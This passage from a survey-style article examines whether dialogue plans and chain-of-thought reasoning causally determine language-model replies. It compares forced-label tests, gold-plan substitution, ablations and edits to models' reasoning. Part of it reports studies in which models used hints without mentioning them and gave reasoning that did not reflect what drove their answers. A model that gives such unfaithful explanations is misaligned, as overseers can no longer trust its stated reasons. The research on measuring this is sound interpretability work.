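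A simpler check is whether the reply matches the plan. In *Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought Elicits Daily Conversation in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, raters score how well a reply agrees with the model's predicted strategy, from 1 to 5. But a generator could ignore its plan and still score high by producing a matching reply from the conversation alone.

### Forcing an act or an emotion

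Xu and colleagues changed the label. They had the generator reply to the contexts of their test dialogues under each of six dialogue acts, regardless of which act the planner would have chosen.

| Forced act | Words per reply | Share of words not in the context | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the context, statement | 5.57 | 0.091 | 0.262 |
| Keep the context, question | 5.21 | 0.038 | 0.220 |
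| Keep the context, answer | 5.58 | 0.094 | 0.269 |
| Switch the context, statement | 8.21 | 0.168 | 0.521 |
| Switch the context, question | 5.85 | 0.152 | 0.460 |
| Switch the context, answer | 8.42 | 0.166 | 0.500 |

The contexts were the same in every row, so the differences must come from the label. They are also in the expected direction, because a reply that changes the subject should bring in new words. Length doesn't explain this, since questions that switch the context are barely longer than questions that keep it, yet their share of new words is four times as high.

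The results are not evidence that every label has its own effect. Forced answers and forced statements score almost the same on all three measures, whether they keep the context or switch it, though they may differ in ways these measures miss. Xu and colleagues also didn't report how often forcing the question label produced a question, which the ideal test requires. Some of the forced acts must have been unsuitable, such as an answer where nobody had asked anything, but the averages don't separate those cases.

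They also compared the replies under each act with the human replies, and found no significant differences between the acts. They suggest that the human replies were a mixture of acts, so forcing any one act would not make the replies more similar to them than forcing another. Similarity to human replies is therefore a poor way to detect the effect of a label.

Comparing the two versions of their system provides a further test, although they didn't present it as one. Reinforcement learning changed only the planner, so both versions used the same generator. The version with the tuned planner received more top ratings but also had more failures. Apart from any noise in the ratings, these differences had to come from the acts the planner chose. In conversations with people, the share of dialogues with at least one switch rose from 38.1% to 48.1%.

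The dialogue in which two people fail to arrange a meal illustrates the same thing. Besides the replies about noodles and vacation plans, the generator produced "You are already in vacation?" under *keep the context, question* and "I thought you were at work" under *keep the context, statement*. All four replies fit their labels, but they come from a single chosen example.

*Emotional Chatting Machine* (2017) reports an earlier experiment that comes closer to the ideal test. The system replied to each post under six different emotions, and people judged whether each reply expressed the assigned emotion. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.757. Of the system's replies, 27.2% both expressed the right emotion and received the top score for content, compared with 22.8% for a simpler model that also received an emotion and 9.0% for a plain network that received none.

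The gap between 27.2% and 9.0% suggests that the emotion label had some effect, but it also reflects any difference in content, since each figure combines judgements of emotion and content. Each post had to receive a reply for all six emotions, including some that hardly suited it, which may be why so few replies met both criteria.

Training a model with a label doesn't guarantee that the label will affect its replies. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) describes a chat model trained with several kinds of control label. One label set how many replies should contain a question mark, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 meant 70%. Another specified how closely the reply should relate to the other person's last message. Every training example included this second label, but the model learned only a very weak connection between it and the replies.

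A label for repetition also failed, because the training data contained too few repetitive replies to learn from. A label for how specific the reply should be had a modest effect. When a person said they were studying law, for example, the lowest setting gave "Sounds like you are a great person!" and a high one gave "That sounds like a rewarding career!" It is therefore risky to generalise from one label to another, even when both were trained in the same way. A system's replies could follow its topic words closely but change little with its planned emotion.

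### Giving the generator the plan of the human reply

Zheng and colleagues tested all three of their planning variables at once by replacing the model's own plan with the gold plan, the labels extracted from the human reply in the test data. They then measured how well the generated reply agreed with the human one. Topic recall is the percentage of the human reply's topic words that also appear in the generated reply. BLEU-2 measures overlap in short sequences of characters, and F1 is again a score out of 100 for agreement between labels.

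| Agreement with the human reply | GPT-2 without labels | Model's own plan | Gold plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic recall | 4.1 | 13.1 | 91.8 |
| Acts (F1) | 47.1 | 52.1 | 89.7 |
| Emotions (F1) | 19.8 | 22.2 | 69.8 |
| BLEU-2 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 19.6 |

The middle column is a baseline that measures agreement with the gold plan when the generator has not received that plan. Its scores are low, but a reply could follow the generator's own plan perfectly and still score badly, because those plans often differed from what the person went on to write.

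Subtracting this baseline gives a gain of 78.7 points for topic words, 37.6 for acts and 47.6 for emotions. A second system, built on a different pretrained model, had similar gains. This is strong evidence that the replies depend on the plan as a whole. The gain for acts probably understates the effect of actually changing the act. There are only four acts, so the model's own plan must often have had the same act as the gold plan that replaced it.

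The test has four weaknesses, which matter more for some labels than for others. One is that gold plans suit the conversation, because a person wrote a sensible reply that fits them. Zheng and colleagues tried no unsuitable plans, so the results don't show what the generator would do if someone planned *happiness* in reply to bad news. It might congratulate the user, or it might express sympathy despite the plan.

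The classifiers that labelled the training data also graded the replies, so a generator that had learned their mistakes would score higher for repeating them. When a reply appears to have the wrong emotion, the error-prone emotion classifier may have mislabelled it, which makes the 69.8 for emotions hard to interpret. Topic recall doesn't have this problem, because a program only has to check whether the topic word is in the reply.

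Using the gold plan also changes all the labels at once. If it contains *sadness* and the topic word *luck*, the generator may write "What bad luck" because of the topic word alone. To measure the effect of the emotion label, someone would have to change *sadness* to *happiness* while keeping the act and the topic words fixed. Until someone does this, the gain for emotions can be attributed only to the plan as a whole.

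The figures are all averages over thousands of conversations. They make it likely that the topic words influenced any given reply, but to explain a particular reply, a developer would have to replace the plan in that conversation and check whether the reply changes.

### Removing labels altogether

Zheng and colleagues also trained versions of the system without some of the labels. Researchers call this an ablation.

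| Version | BLEU-2 | Topic recall | Acts (F1) | Emotions (F1) | Distinct character pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 6.2 | 13.1 | 52.1 | 22.2 | 11.57% |
| No understanding variables | 6.1 | 12.7 | 52.2 | 22.8 | 11.27% |
| No planning variables | 5.3 | 5.0 | 46.1 | 19.4 | 9.01% |

Nearly every measure drops when the planning variables are removed, and the system then does about as well as GPT-2 with a minimum reply length and no labels. Removing the understanding variables changes almost nothing, though the scores for acts and emotions rise slightly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that planning contributes most to their method.

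The understanding variables make little difference even though the model predicts them well. Its F1 score for topic words is 98.7, even higher than its scores for acts and emotions. The labels probably add little because they repeat information already in the user's message. The ablation suggests that the system would usually reply in much the same way without them, so a sympathetic reply after the concert message is labelled *sadness* doesn't show that the label led to the sympathy.

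An ablation compares two separately trained networks. A network that never had understanding variables can learn to get the same information directly from the message, while the network that has them may still use them. To find out whether it does, someone would have to change *sadness* to *happiness* in the finished system and check whether the plan or the reply changed. Zheng and colleagues report no such test. The ablation results also can't explain a particular reply, because the network without planning variables did not produce it.

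One test removed the minimum length for the finished system's list of topic words. Topic recall fell from 13.1 to 2.7, while the score for acts stayed at 52.0.

Deleting a plan from a trained model's input avoids the problem of retraining but can still give a misleading result. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) demonstrates this with language models that act as customer-service agents. At one point in each task, the agent could look up either of two useful records, A or B. The researchers gave it a plan that put A first, an otherwise identical plan that put B first, or no plan.

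On 96 retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna chose A 90.89% of the time under the A plan, 84.90% with no plan, and 0.26% under the B plan. Removing the A plan therefore changed the choice by only about 6 percentage points, whereas replacing it with the B plan changed it by more than 90. The two results are related by simple addition:

(A plan − B plan) = (A plan − no plan) + (no plan − B plan)

90.63 = 5.99 + 84.64

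The model usually chose A anyway, so removing an instruction to choose A made little difference. The same could easily happen in chat. If a question is the natural reply to a message, deleting the plan *question* will leave most replies unchanged, even when the generator would have given information instead under the plan *inform*.

The model's choice without a plan can also depend on trivial details. On 20 retail tasks where A came first in the account list, Luna chose A 96.7% of the time without a plan. When the researchers reversed the list, Luna never chose A. The measured effect of removing the A plan therefore rose from 3.3 to 100 percentage points, although the effect of switching between the plans was 100 points with either order.

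These experiments measured which record the agent opened, not how it worded a reply. The researchers also supplied the plans, so the results show how well a model follows instructions, not whether it uses its own plans. Following the plan had little visible benefit. When Luna went on to finish a set of retail tasks, it succeeded in 80.0% of attempts without a plan, 77.8% with the A plan and 75.6% with the B plan. Differences of this size could be due to chance.

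### Strategies for emotional support

Another comparison uses ESConv, a collection of 1,053 conversations in which trained crowd workers supported people with problems such as a break-up or a job crisis. Before writing each message, supporters chose one of eight strategies, such as *self-disclosure* or *providing suggestions*. The team that collected the conversations finetuned one version of BlenderBot, a chat model, on the conversations alone (*vanilla*) and another to write a strategy label before each reply. They tested the second version with labels from three sources. The model predicted the strategy in the *joint* condition, received the human supporter's choice in the *oracle* condition, and received a randomly drawn strategy in the *random* condition, where common strategies were more likely to be drawn.

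| Version | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 5.45 | 15.43 |
| Joint | 5.35 | 15.46 |
| Oracle | 6.31 | 17.90 |

Both measures reflect overlap with the human reply. Using the human supporter's strategies improved the scores, but using the model's own strategies was no better than using none. *MISC* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that the joint model predicted the human strategy only 28.57% of the time in its test. This helps to explain the difference, because the oracle condition would have changed the label in most cases.

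The gain from the human strategy is much smaller than the one in Zheng and colleagues' test, where BLEU-2 rose from 6.2 to 19.6. The datasets and languages differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a gold plan with topic words reveals some of the words in the human reply, whereas a strategy label such as *self-disclosure* fits thousands of sentences. A generator could therefore follow the label every time and hardly gain in word overlap.

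The random condition is better evidence of whether the replies depend on the strategy. People talked to pairs of systems, and in 100 comparisons they preferred the joint version 56 times and the random version 36 times, with 8 ties. If the generator ignored its strategy label, the source of the label wouldn't matter, and the two versions should have done equally well. The result therefore suggests that the strategies affected the replies. It doesn't establish that a reply labelled *self-disclosure* disclosed anything, because nobody checked the replies against their labels. The conversations also diverged after the first few messages, so the test didn't compare replies in the same context.

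The joint version beat the vanilla one by 51 to 34, although their overlap scores were similar. For skill at comforting, the joint version beat random strategies by only 47 to 39, which could be chance.

In their own model, Tu and colleagues give the generator a combination of all eight strategies, weighted by probability. When they removed the strategies, BLEU-2 fell from 7.31 to 7.09 and ROUGE-L from 17.91 to 16.75. They describe this decline as dramatic, but removing the description of the user's situation reduced BLEU-2 much further, to 6.35.

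Reducing the mixture to its most probable strategy lowered BLEU-2 to 6.30, below the score with no strategies. The results on other measures were less clear. But if the mixture is what helps, showing a user only the top strategy would leave out part of what the generator received.

### Plans taken from another conversation

An experiment in *CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, November 2026) comes closest to supplying plans that don't fit the dialogue. Qi and Inaba expand short, artificial counselling dialogues into full sessions. A planner first produces a sequence of dialogue acts for both client and counsellor, such as *open question*, *hesitation* and *reflection*. A language model then writes the session from the short dialogue and this plan. For 600 dialogues, they compared sessions written with the dialogue's own plan, with a plan made for a different dialogue, and with no plan. Two other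 language models scored the sessions from 0 to 5.

| Plan | Average quality |
|---|---|
| None | 2.43 |
| Made for a different dialogue | 3.41 |
| Made for this dialogue | 4.24 |

The writing model was the same throughout, so the sessions depended on the plan. A plan meant for a different client still produced more than half of the total improvement. Such a plan can't have helped by suiting the client's problem, but it may have given the session a sensible length and more variety, since all the plans follow patterns learned from role-play sessions between trained counsellors. A better conversation is therefore weak evidence that the acts in its plan were right or that they explain what the counsellor said.

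Qi and Inaba also measured how closely the sessions followed their plans. A language model labelled the acts in each session, and a program found the longest series of acts that occurred in the same order in both the plan and the session. If the plan is *question, reflection, suggestion* and the session contains *question, affirmation, suggestion*, two of the three acts match. On average, 57.7% of the acts in a session matched. The measure is strict because merged, added or differently labelled acts count as mismatches. The instructions also allowed departures from the plan where the conversation required them.

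But the 57.7% has no baseline. Counselling sessions contain many of the same acts in a similar order, so a session could fairly often match a plan it had never received. The researchers already had the sessions that were written with another dialogue's plan. They could have labelled these and compared each with both the plan it received and the plan made for its own dialogue, but they report only quality scores for them.

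## Plans that large language models write before answering

The plans in Qi and Inaba's experiment were sequences of dialogue acts, such as *inform, question*. A plan that a language model writes in full sentences can also include reasons, so it resembles an explanation more closely. Researchers still have to test whether the answer depends on the plan.

### How an emotional-support model learns to plan

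In Zhu and colleagues' emotional-support model, the *context* part of the reasoning describes the person's situation, *cognition* describes how they interpret it, *emotion* describes how they feel as a result, and *support plan* describes what the reply should do. For the concert message, the model might write that the user has tickets but has fallen ill, that they expect to miss the concert, that they are disappointed, and that the reply should offer sympathy and then ask a question. The first three parts are understanding variables, and the fourth is the plan.

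The human supporters in the training data left no record of their reasoning, so the four larger language models that wrote the training examples had to infer it. Each received the conversation, the human supporter's reply and the strategies behind it. In the training examples the plan comes before the reply, but the larger models wrote it after reading the reply, as a post-hoc explanation of someone else's words. Training on these examples should still give the plan some influence on the trained model's reply, as with Zheng and colleagues' topic words, because the plan describes the reply that follows.

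Zhu and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correctly formatted output and strategies close to the human supporter's. If the human offered reassurance and then asked a question, but the model only asked a question, it received half the reward for strategies. The reward did not depend on whether the reply followed the plan.

The evaluation measured overlap with the human replies and agreement with the human strategies. It also used simulated conversations, in which GPT-5 played the person seeking help and judged whether the problem had been solved. In one version of the system, the success rate was 16.2% without written reasoning, 26.2% with it, and 40.0% after reinforcement learning. When GPT-5 played the supporter, it never succeeded, which raises doubts about what this score measures. Three annotators ranked 50 conversations from each of three systems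 and preferred the two that had both reasoning and reinforcement learning.

The reasoning versions had about four times as many training examples, because each of the four larger models contributed a set. The extra examples can't explain the whole improvement, since reasoning from just one larger model raised the share of exactly matched strategies from 23.6% to between 26.7% and 28.5%. Training on written plans therefore seems to help. But Zhu and colleagues never changed a plan while keeping the conversation fixed, so they did not test whether a reply depends on the plan before it.

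The four headings come from *CARE* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system by several of the same researchers. They tested it by removing one heading at a time. Agreement with the human strategy fell from 30.3% to only 29.6% without the support plan, and to 26.3% without any reasoning. The other headings may have made up for the missing plan, and removing a plan can miss an effect that would show up if it were replaced with a different one.

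An example in *CARE* suggests how much a plan can influence how people read a reply. A person who has lost their job is sure that others were talking about them. The human supporter says that someone would have spoken up if it were a major problem, and advises the person to focus on finding work. *CARE* criticises this reply for playing down the person's concern. Its own system's reply is almost word for word the same, but the paper praises that reply for challenging a distorted belief and credits the four reasoning steps.

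Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, use only short strategy labels, as Ma and colleagues do. They simulate how a conversation might continue under different strategies and use the estimated results to train a model to choose a strategy. A language model then writes the reply for the chosen strategy.

### Editing a plan that has one correct outcome

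*Breaking the Chain*, by Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, reports the most direct test of whether language models use the structures they write. It covers twelve open models, whose weights anyone can download, and four tasks:

- In RiceChem, the model marks checklist items about a student's chemistry answer as true or false. The grade is the number of true items.
- In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, then decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim.
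- In TabFact, it writes a formal query that checks a statement against a table, then gives the result of the query.
- In CRUXEval, it records the values of the variables at each step of a short program, then gives the program's output.

In each task, the model first writes a structure m and an answer y. The researchers then edit the structure, present the edited version m* as the beginning of the model's own response, and have the model write only the answer. The original input stays the same. A fixed rule C turns each structure into one answer, so the researchers know exactly which answer m* implies.

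Their first measure, F_ID, is the share of cases in which the model's original answer matches its own structure. ("ID" stands for "in-distribution", meaning that nobody has intervened.) The second, F_Strong, also requires the new answer y* to match the edited structure:

F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(mᵢ*) = yᵢ*]

N is the number of cases, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

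In one RiceChem case, a student explains why each successive electron is harder to remove from silicon. Qwen-3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, marked seven of the eight checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed the item about how potential energy relates to ionization energy from true to false. The edited checklist implied a grade of 6, and the model gave 6. This case counts as a success on both measures.

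For a second student's answer, the model marked four checklist items true but gave a grade of 6. Somov and colleagues describe this checklist as supporting a 6, although the task's rule makes it a 4. When they substituted the correct checklist, which had two true items, the model gave a 2, as the rule requires. The case still fails both measures under that rule because the original grade did not match the original checklist.

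The table shows averages over the twelve models. The third column counts matches with the edited structure, whether or not the original answer matched the original structure. The gaps are calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Task | Matches own structure (F_ID) | Matches edited structure | Matches both (F_Strong) | Gap between F_ID and F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points |
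| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap of around 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks. These figures are slightly lower than their results for all twelve models and match the averages when the largest model is excluded. They conclude that the structures influence the answers but do not reliably determine them.

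The gap overstates how often models bypass the checklist, however, because F_Strong gives a model two chances to fail. Suppose a model always uses its checklist but miscounts at random one time in five. It would match its own checklist 80% of the time, but both the original and the edited one only 64% of the time. The gap would be 16 points even though the model never bypassed the checklist.

Comparing the second and third columns avoids this problem. On RiceChem, the models matched the edited checklists almost as often as their own, and on TabFact they matched the edited queries more often than their own. The match rate fell sharply only on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval.

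Some results are too extreme for random slips to explain. On CRUXEval, the answers of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own record of the program 74% of the time but the edited record only 17% of the time. Somov and colleagues illustrate the task with a program that adds 1 to a number and doubles the result. For the number 3, the record shows 4 and the output is 8. If someone changes the 4 to a 7, the record implies an output of 14, but a model that works directly from the program will still answer 8.

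That answer is correct for the program but unfaithful to the edited record. Someone who wanted the right output would prefer it, unless they had edited the record to control the output.

### Corrections, stronger instructions and training

Somov and colleagues corrected the model's structure if it was wrong and introduced an error, which they call a counterfactual edit, if it was right. Most models followed the errors more often than the corrections, especially on RiceChem and TabFact. The researchers conclude that edits disrupt good answers more easily than they repair bad ones.

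The comparison between the two kinds of edit is flawed because corrections apply only where the model had already made a mistake, and those cases are probably harder. The result still matters to developers who want to debug a dialogue system by fixing its plans, since they would be making corrections.

The models may have failed to follow some edits because they weren't told that the structure might have been changed. The researchers therefore tried warning them of possible edits and telling them to trust the structure. The strongest prompt described the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", to be followed even against common sense. Across the twelve models, this raised average F_Strong only from 46% to 48% on RiceChem and from 46% to 51% on AVeriTeC.

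The results behind these averages vary widely. On AVeriTeC, F_Strong rose from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B but fell from 10% to 1% for Qwen3-235B. The larger model's accuracy also fell to zero, although the task has only two possible verdicts. Guessing would have done better, so the model may have been writing answers that the program couldn't read.

Training had more effect. The researchers trained two models on pairs of answers to prefer the one that followed the edited structure over the one that stuck to the original answer. F_Strong for Qwen-3 8B rose from 52% to 73% on RiceChem. Both models improved on CRUXEval, the first from 30% to 37% and the second from 22% to 34%, although the second model's results varied widely between training runs.

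On AVeriTeC, the same training raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its agreement with its own checklists from 72% to 93%. A person reading the checklists and verdicts would have found the trained model much more convincing, but it was no better at following edits (F_Strong fell from 31% to 29%).

### When a tool calculates the answer

Some of the models may have used the structure but got the final calculation wrong, so Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that applies the rule C. Each model only had to copy its structure into a request, and the tool's result counted as the answer. In most cases the gap fell below 3 points. For Qwen-3 8B on AVeriTeC, it fell from 41 points to at most 3. Two small models still had gaps of 26 and 18 points on RiceChem, apparently because they struggled to write the request correctly.

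Somov and colleagues generally take this improvement as a sign that difficulty with the calculation caused much of the original gap. For CRUXEval, however, they conclude that the stronger models could do the calculation but bypassed the record and worked from the program. The tool experiment can't decide between these explanations, because the tool both does the calculation and keeps the model from writing its own answer.

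The results without the tool are more helpful for telling miscalculation from bypassing. On RiceChem, the model only has to count up to eight items, and larger models generally had smaller gaps, as we would expect if the small models were miscounting. On CRUXEval, the model that was best at predicting outputs had the largest gap. That model should have done well if the problem were calculation, so bypassing is the more likely explanation there.

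A more direct test would give the model the edited structure without the original input. If the model then gave the answer the structure implies, but gave a different answer when it also had the input, that would show that it can calculate the answer from the structure but bypasses the structure when the input is present. Somov and colleagues don't report such a test.

An answer that is made to follow the structure also inherits its mistakes. With the tool, average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval. Badly written requests may account for some of the decline. The rest suggests that the models had been using the original input to make up for errors in the structures they wrote. Designers of dialogue systems face the same trade-off when they decide how much of the conversation to give the generator.

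### Why this test doesn't transfer directly to conversation

No fixed rule turns a dialogue plan into a single reply. The plan *inform, question; luck, concert* fits "What bad luck. Will you still go to the concert?" and thousands of other replies. A tester therefore has to use the plan-replacement test and compare how often replies fit under two plans. Testing corrections is even harder because it requires a correct plan, and several plans may suit the same message.

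Topic words come closest to Somov and colleagues' tasks, because a program can check whether a replacement such as *medicine* appears in the reply.

Their results suggest that difficulty with calculation is unlikely to matter much in chat, since any current language model can write a question when the plan calls for one. Bypassing the plan is a more serious possibility. Without a checklist, the models reached the right verdict on AVeriTeC 82% of the time on average, so they had little need of one. Similarly, a model can respond to "I've caught a cold" with sympathy without any plan.

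### Reasoning in ordinary prose

Most written plans have no checklist or query. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model works towards its answer in ordinary prose. Researchers have studied the faithfulness of this prose since 2023. Turpin and colleagues added cues favouring a particular answer to the prompt. The models often followed the cue and gave reasons that did not mention it. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning, for example by cutting it short or replacing it with dots, and checked whether the answer changed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises their finding as evidence that the reasoning may not be faithful, especially in larger models.

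In tests, models trained specifically to reason have also often failed to mention the hints they used. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which such models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. They first reproduced the problem with three small models. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When models switched to the suggested answer, their reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of cases.

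Zaman and Srivastava then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one, so the reasoning had affected some answers even though it left out the hint. They also found that part of the hint's influence on the answer passed through reasoning that never mentioned it. The same could happen with a dialogue plan. The labels *sadness* and *question* don't mention the user's cold, but the cold may have led to the label *sadness*, which may then have made the reply sympathetic. The plan would be informative about the reply but omit the original cause.

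Another of their arguments is less convincing. They generated many responses to each prompt and calculated how often a set of responses included at least one that mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, close to 90% of sets of 16 did, which they take as a sign that the reasoning is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if only one response in ten mentions the hint, a set of 16 will include such a response about 80% of the time. Users normally receive only one response, so a mention of the hint in another response doesn't make the explanation they receive more complete.

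### Editing a model's draft

Reasoning models write a long draft before their final answer. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, edited the drafts of six open models answering multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, they inserted a step that relabelled the options or introduced an error into the chosen one. A model passed if it identified the change and kept its conclusion, or accepted the change and adjusted its conclusion to match. On difficult science questions, the models' average pass rates ranged from 46% to 58%.

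In another experiment, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of the draft. On the science questions, the final answer matched the new conclusion in only 20% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these edits announced a different answer without giving a reason, and a model might reasonably ignore them. R1-32B, one of the larger models, followed 17% of such announcements but 43% of conclusions that came with a plausible argument. It followed 63% of the plausible ones when it had to answer immediately, without writing an explanation first, so it was evidently still doing some reasoning in the explanation after the draft.

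*RFEval* begins a model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a wrong answer and lets the model continue. The model passes a case if its reasoning and answer are consistent both with and without the argument, and if the argument changes the position taken in either the reasoning or the answer. The model may reject the argument if it identifies the flaw. Across twelve open reasoning models and seven kinds of task, 49.7% of cases failed. Most failed because the model was inconsistent after the argument was inserted, such as when it returned to its original answer without explanation. Fewer failed because the argument had no influence at all.

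In *RFEval*, the pass rate was 24% for programming, 28% for mathematics and 70% for legal questions. The researchers suggest that an error in mathematics forces the model to change course, often without acknowledging it, whereas a legal question allows several defensible positions. Conversation resembles law in this respect, so a chat model might more easily continue coherently from an unusual plan, but *RFEval* includes no conversations.

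Both studies found that reinforcement learning can weaken the connection between reasoning and answer. In Xiong and colleagues' study, the share of R1-32B's answers that followed the edited conclusions fell after further reinforcement learning, from 41% to 30% on the science questions and from 82% to 50% on simpler factual ones. In *RFEval*, adding reinforcement learning after ordinary finetuning lowered the pass rate of one model from 60% to 46% and of another from 61% to 51%. The usual rewards depend on the format and the final answer, not on whether the answer follows from the reasoning. The emotional-support models' rewards also leave out whether the reply follows from the plan, so they might have the same effect.

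Edits can still control answers quite well if a program enforces them throughout generation. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026), in *Answer Engineering*, used rules to correct a model's reasoning as it generated each answer about patients with sudden hearing loss. For the target condition, the share of answers that complied with the clinical protocol rose from 25.1% to 83.5%. They aimed to steer the model, and the rules could insert required words. The result is good evidence that answers can be controlled, but it doesn't show that the model's unedited reasoning was faithful.

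### Removing a step from the model's memory

Editing a model's written reasoning doesn't change its weights, so a fact deleted from the text may still be stored there and affect the answer. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore distinguish contextual faithfulness (how the written text affects the answer) from parametric faithfulness (whether the text reflects what is stored in the weights).

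To test the second, they have a model write its reasoning, then retrain it slightly so that one step becomes less probable. They then ask the question again and have the model answer without writing any reasoning. The drop in the probability of its original answer y measures the importance of step i:

p(y | M) − p(y | M⁽ⁱ⁾*)

M is the original model, and M⁽ⁱ⁾* is the model after unlearning step i. The researchers also checked whether the retraining caused general damage. Typically, at least 95% of the model's answers to other questions stayed the same.

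If the answer changes after the model unlearns a reasoning step, the step probably reflected something the model was using. An unchanged answer may mean that the reasoning was unfaithful, that the unlearning failed, or that the model had another way to reach the same answer. The test therefore gives a minimum for how often the reasoning is faithful. Unlearning a step often changed the answer, though people generally didn't find the important steps plausible as explanations.

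The method suits steps that state facts, but it is harder to apply to a plan such as "ask a question", which records a decision about one reply. Making the model less likely to write that plan might just make it ask fewer questions.

The two kinds of faithfulness need not occur together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, from November 2026, finds them "related but asymmetric" and proposes a training method that can target either one. In a dialogue system, contextual faithfulness matters most to someone who wants to change a reply by editing the plan, while parametric faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to know what the model relied on.

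### When a model needs its written reasoning

Several recent findings suggest that faithfulness depends on how hard the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well, but that models also keep writing it long after settling on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests this by inserting errors into the reasoning and, as its subtitle puts it, finds that "task difficulty shapes the causal role of chain-of-thought".

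The models in the editing experiments are much less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026. The leading closed models are difficult to test because their developers often prevent outsiders from editing the reasoning. *RFEval* inserted reasoning through ordinary messages instead, but the models often treated it as something the user had written. More capable models can do more without written steps, which could make their plans less necessary for easy tasks. They may also take on harder tasks that do require written steps.

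Most chat replies are easy to write. A current language model can answer the concert message well without a plan, so writing one first may have little effect on the reply. Counselling sessions are harder, for example when the supporter has to connect what the person has just said with a subject from twenty turns earlier. Written plans seem more likely to affect the replies in these sessions, which would be a good place to test them by editing one part of the plan at a time.

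## Influences on the reply that do not pass through the labels

A reply can change with the plan and still get most of its content from something else. The designers' third premise, coverage, is that little that matters reaches the reply outside the plan. In the system that Zheng and colleagues built, the user's message can reach the reply through the labels the planner chooses or directly, by the bypass. Nothing restricts the bypass, because the generator receives every earlier utterance along with the plan.

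Replacing the plan while keeping the conversation fixed tests the path through the labels. To test the bypass, someone would have to change the conversation and keep the plan the same. Suppose the plan stays at *inform, question; luck, concert*, but the user's message mentions a lost ticket instead of a cold. If the reply changes from "What bad luck. Will you still go to the concert?" to "What bad luck. Can the concert hall print you another one?", the difference must have come through the bypass. Zheng and colleagues didn't run this test, but their results allow a rough estimate of a related quantity, how much of a reply the labels leave open.

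### How much the plan leaves open

The estimate uses perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each token of a text. It is easier to work with as a number of bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For a human reply of n tokens, the average uncertainty H and the perplexity are

H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | everything before wᵢ)

perplexity = 2^H

GPT-2 without labels had a perplexity of 21.2 on the human replies in the test data. The system with labels had a perplexity of 12.5 when it received the gold plan. In bits per token, that is

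log₂ 21.2 ≈ 4.41 and log₂ 12.5 ≈ 3.64

The gold plan is therefore associated with a reduction of about 17%. With the second pretrained model, perplexity fell from 23.5 to 13.5, a reduction of just under 18%.

An average utterance in the test data has 15.7 tokens, so a typical human reply has about 69 bits of uncertainty without a plan and about 57 with the gold plan. A plan this short could hardly reduce the uncertainty much further, because it carries at most 17.6 bits: 12.6 for one topic word from a list of 6,000, 2 for one of four acts and 3 for one of eight emotions. Even a generator that used the plan perfectly would leave more than 50 bits of uncertainty.

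The 17% figure is rough because it compares two networks trained on different material, so some of the difference may come from training with labels rather than from the plan itself. The gold topic words also reveal part of the human reply. The model's own plans would presumably help less, but Zheng and colleagues report no perplexity for them, because the calculation would have to cover every plan the model might have written.

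Both networks had read the conversation, so the remaining 57 bits reflect what neither the conversation nor the plan determines about the reply. Much of this is harmless, such as the choice between "What bad luck" and "How unlucky". The 57 bits therefore don't measure the bypass either. To measure it in bits, someone would have to train another generator on plans alone, then see how much its uncertainty fell when it also received the conversation.

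Bits also don't measure importance. "You should go to the concert" and "You shouldn't go to the concert" can have the same plan (*directive; concert*) and differ by a single token, but that token is the most important part of the reply to someone with a cold. Zheng and colleagues conclude from the perplexities that much of the reply remains unlabelled, and they suggest finer-grained labels.

### Models that predict only from named concepts

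Researchers who classify images have tried closing the bypass altogether. In a concept bottleneck model, one network h converts an input x into scores ĉ for a list of named concepts, and a second network g works out the answer from those scores alone:

ĉ = h(x), ŷ = g(ĉ)

To identify a bird in a photograph, for example, the first network might score its wing colour and beak shape, and the second would identify the bird from those scores alone. A dialogue system built this way would write its reply from the labels, without access to the conversation.

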